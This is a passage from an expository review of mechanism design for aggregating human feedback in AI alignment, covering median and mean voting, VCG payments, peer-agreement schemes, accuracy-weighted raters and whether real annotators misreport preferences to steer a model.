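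Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, deliberately leave out how strongly people hold their preferences. They study how to combine reported preferences, not how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. In one of their strategyproof rules, each person votes for one of two answers to each query, so nobody can exaggerate the size of a vote. Another rule follows one person chosen at random. In the caution example, that would give an average payoff of about −0.07, which is better than the median but worse than choosing −1.

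A mean reflects the intensity of preferences only if people report it honestly. If raters can claim any weight between −1 and 1, the 60% who slightly prefer caution will claim 1. With the other 40% at −1, the mean is 0.2, and the agent makes the same choice as it would under a majority vote. Using the median therefore loses information about intensity only if raters would have reported it honestly.

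Anonymous comparisons can hide how strongly people feel, even if everyone answers honestly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns mainly from high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value from such comparisons alone.

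### Charging people for their influence

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly how strong their preferences are. Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism*, each person pays an amount equal to the total loss her report causes the others. Suppose a bold assistant is worth 3 to Ana, and a cautious one is worth 2 each to Ben and Chloe. The cautious one wins by 4 to 3. Without Ben's report, the bold one would have won by 3 to 2, so his report leaves the other two worse off by 1 in total, and he pays 1. Chloe also pays 1 for the same reason. Ana could win by claiming that the bold assistant was worth 5 to her, but she would then pay 4 for something worth 3.

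*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who find it easier to compare options than to put a price on them. Its main example is a grid operator that asks households to change when they use electricity. The operator estimates each household's costs from *K* comparisons, then uses the estimates to decide who should adjust and what to pay them. The most a household can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*. This holds for any pattern of false answers, including one that changes between questions, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only raters who answer as if they had some other fixed set of preferences.

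The guarantee holds only if costs are linear in known features, honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise, and people can be compensated with money. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market. Applying it to a language model would mean charging or paying raters according to how their opinions affected others, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

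VCG payments are also vulnerable to people who lie together. If the cautious assistant were worth only 1 each to Ben and Chloe, the bold one should win by 3 to 2. But if each claims that the cautious one is worth 10, it wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough for it to win.

### Rewarding effort and accuracy

Some raters don't care how the model behaves and just want to finish quickly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to put in and whether to tell the truth. Paying two raters when they agree would not be enough, since both could always pick the first answer. The researchers propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and three properties it should have, one of which concerns ruling out uninformed equilibria like this one. They say only that they "hope to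 prove" it has all three.

Hao and Duan instead reward accuracy with influence. In their model, workers report how likely a statement is to be true, for example that a road is congested. The platform later learns the answer and updates each worker's weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t \left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}\right) .$$

The step size α controls how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8, so she can expect to keep more of her weight by reporting honestly.

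Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the platform gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 1/2 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger one. The same worker then expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8. The standard Hedge algorithm, which shrinks weights exponentially as errors grow, also rewards exaggeration. With a learning rate of 1, a worker who is 90% sure expects to keep 93.6% of her weight if she reports 90% and 93.8% if she reports 95%. Another common approach is to judge workers by how well they agree with the majority, which rewards them for copying it.

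Hao and Duan prove that their platform's average loss per round approaches that of the best single worker. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. But the method needs a correct answer to check against, and many questions about a language model's style or values have none. It also assumes that workers want influence for its own sake. Someone who cared about the model's behaviour could gain influence by answering honestly on questions the platform can check, then use that influence on questions it can't check.

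### Less room for teaching

Rules that discourage lying can also make teaching harder. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters don't choose which answers to compare, so they can't look for the most informative examples. They also can't change individual labels after deciding which preferences to report, a restriction meant to avoid confusing manipulation with the correction of random mistakes. The paper's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a rater who marks down one good answer to discourage a habit.

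A median also gives more accurate workers no extra weight. If one of three workers knows that a road is congested and the others put the chance at 40% and 50%, the median is 50%, however often the first worker has been right before. Hao and Duan prove that the median's total loss relative to the best worker can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang, 2020) discourages lying by having people do some of the work themselves. A robot watches several people work, then acts to increase their total payoff. If the people's own work produces a large enough share of the rewards, each person does best by working according to her real preferences. For instance, if faking a preference makes a person's own work worth 5 points less to her and the robot's contribution worth only 3 points more, she ends up 2 points worse off.

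The same loss can discourage helpful teaching. In the paperclip game, giving up 0.02 points to teach the agent made sense because the agent's batch was about 45 times as large as the person's. If she had made most of the output herself, she would have gained much less from teaching.

### Evidence about real raters

None of these studies measured how often real annotators misreport their preferences to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite research in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers lied in screening questions, but they did so to get better-paid tasks, not to influence an AI. Hao and Duan's own experiments use simulated workers and measurements from radio receivers. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real people's preferences, including preferences between language-model responses, to illustrate what different rules would do, but don't test whether people would report their preferences honestly.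 An and Du's 2026 review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

The incentive to misreport may be weak in large projects. If 1,000 people each report a number and the agent takes the mean, a rater who exaggerates by 0.4 moves the result by 0.0004. Many paid annotators may also never use the model they help train. The incentive is stronger when few people rate a topic or when a group coordinates. An experiment could measure how the incentive affects ratings by giving raters a stake in the model's behaviour and telling some that the model will follow the mean of their ratings and others that it will follow the median.
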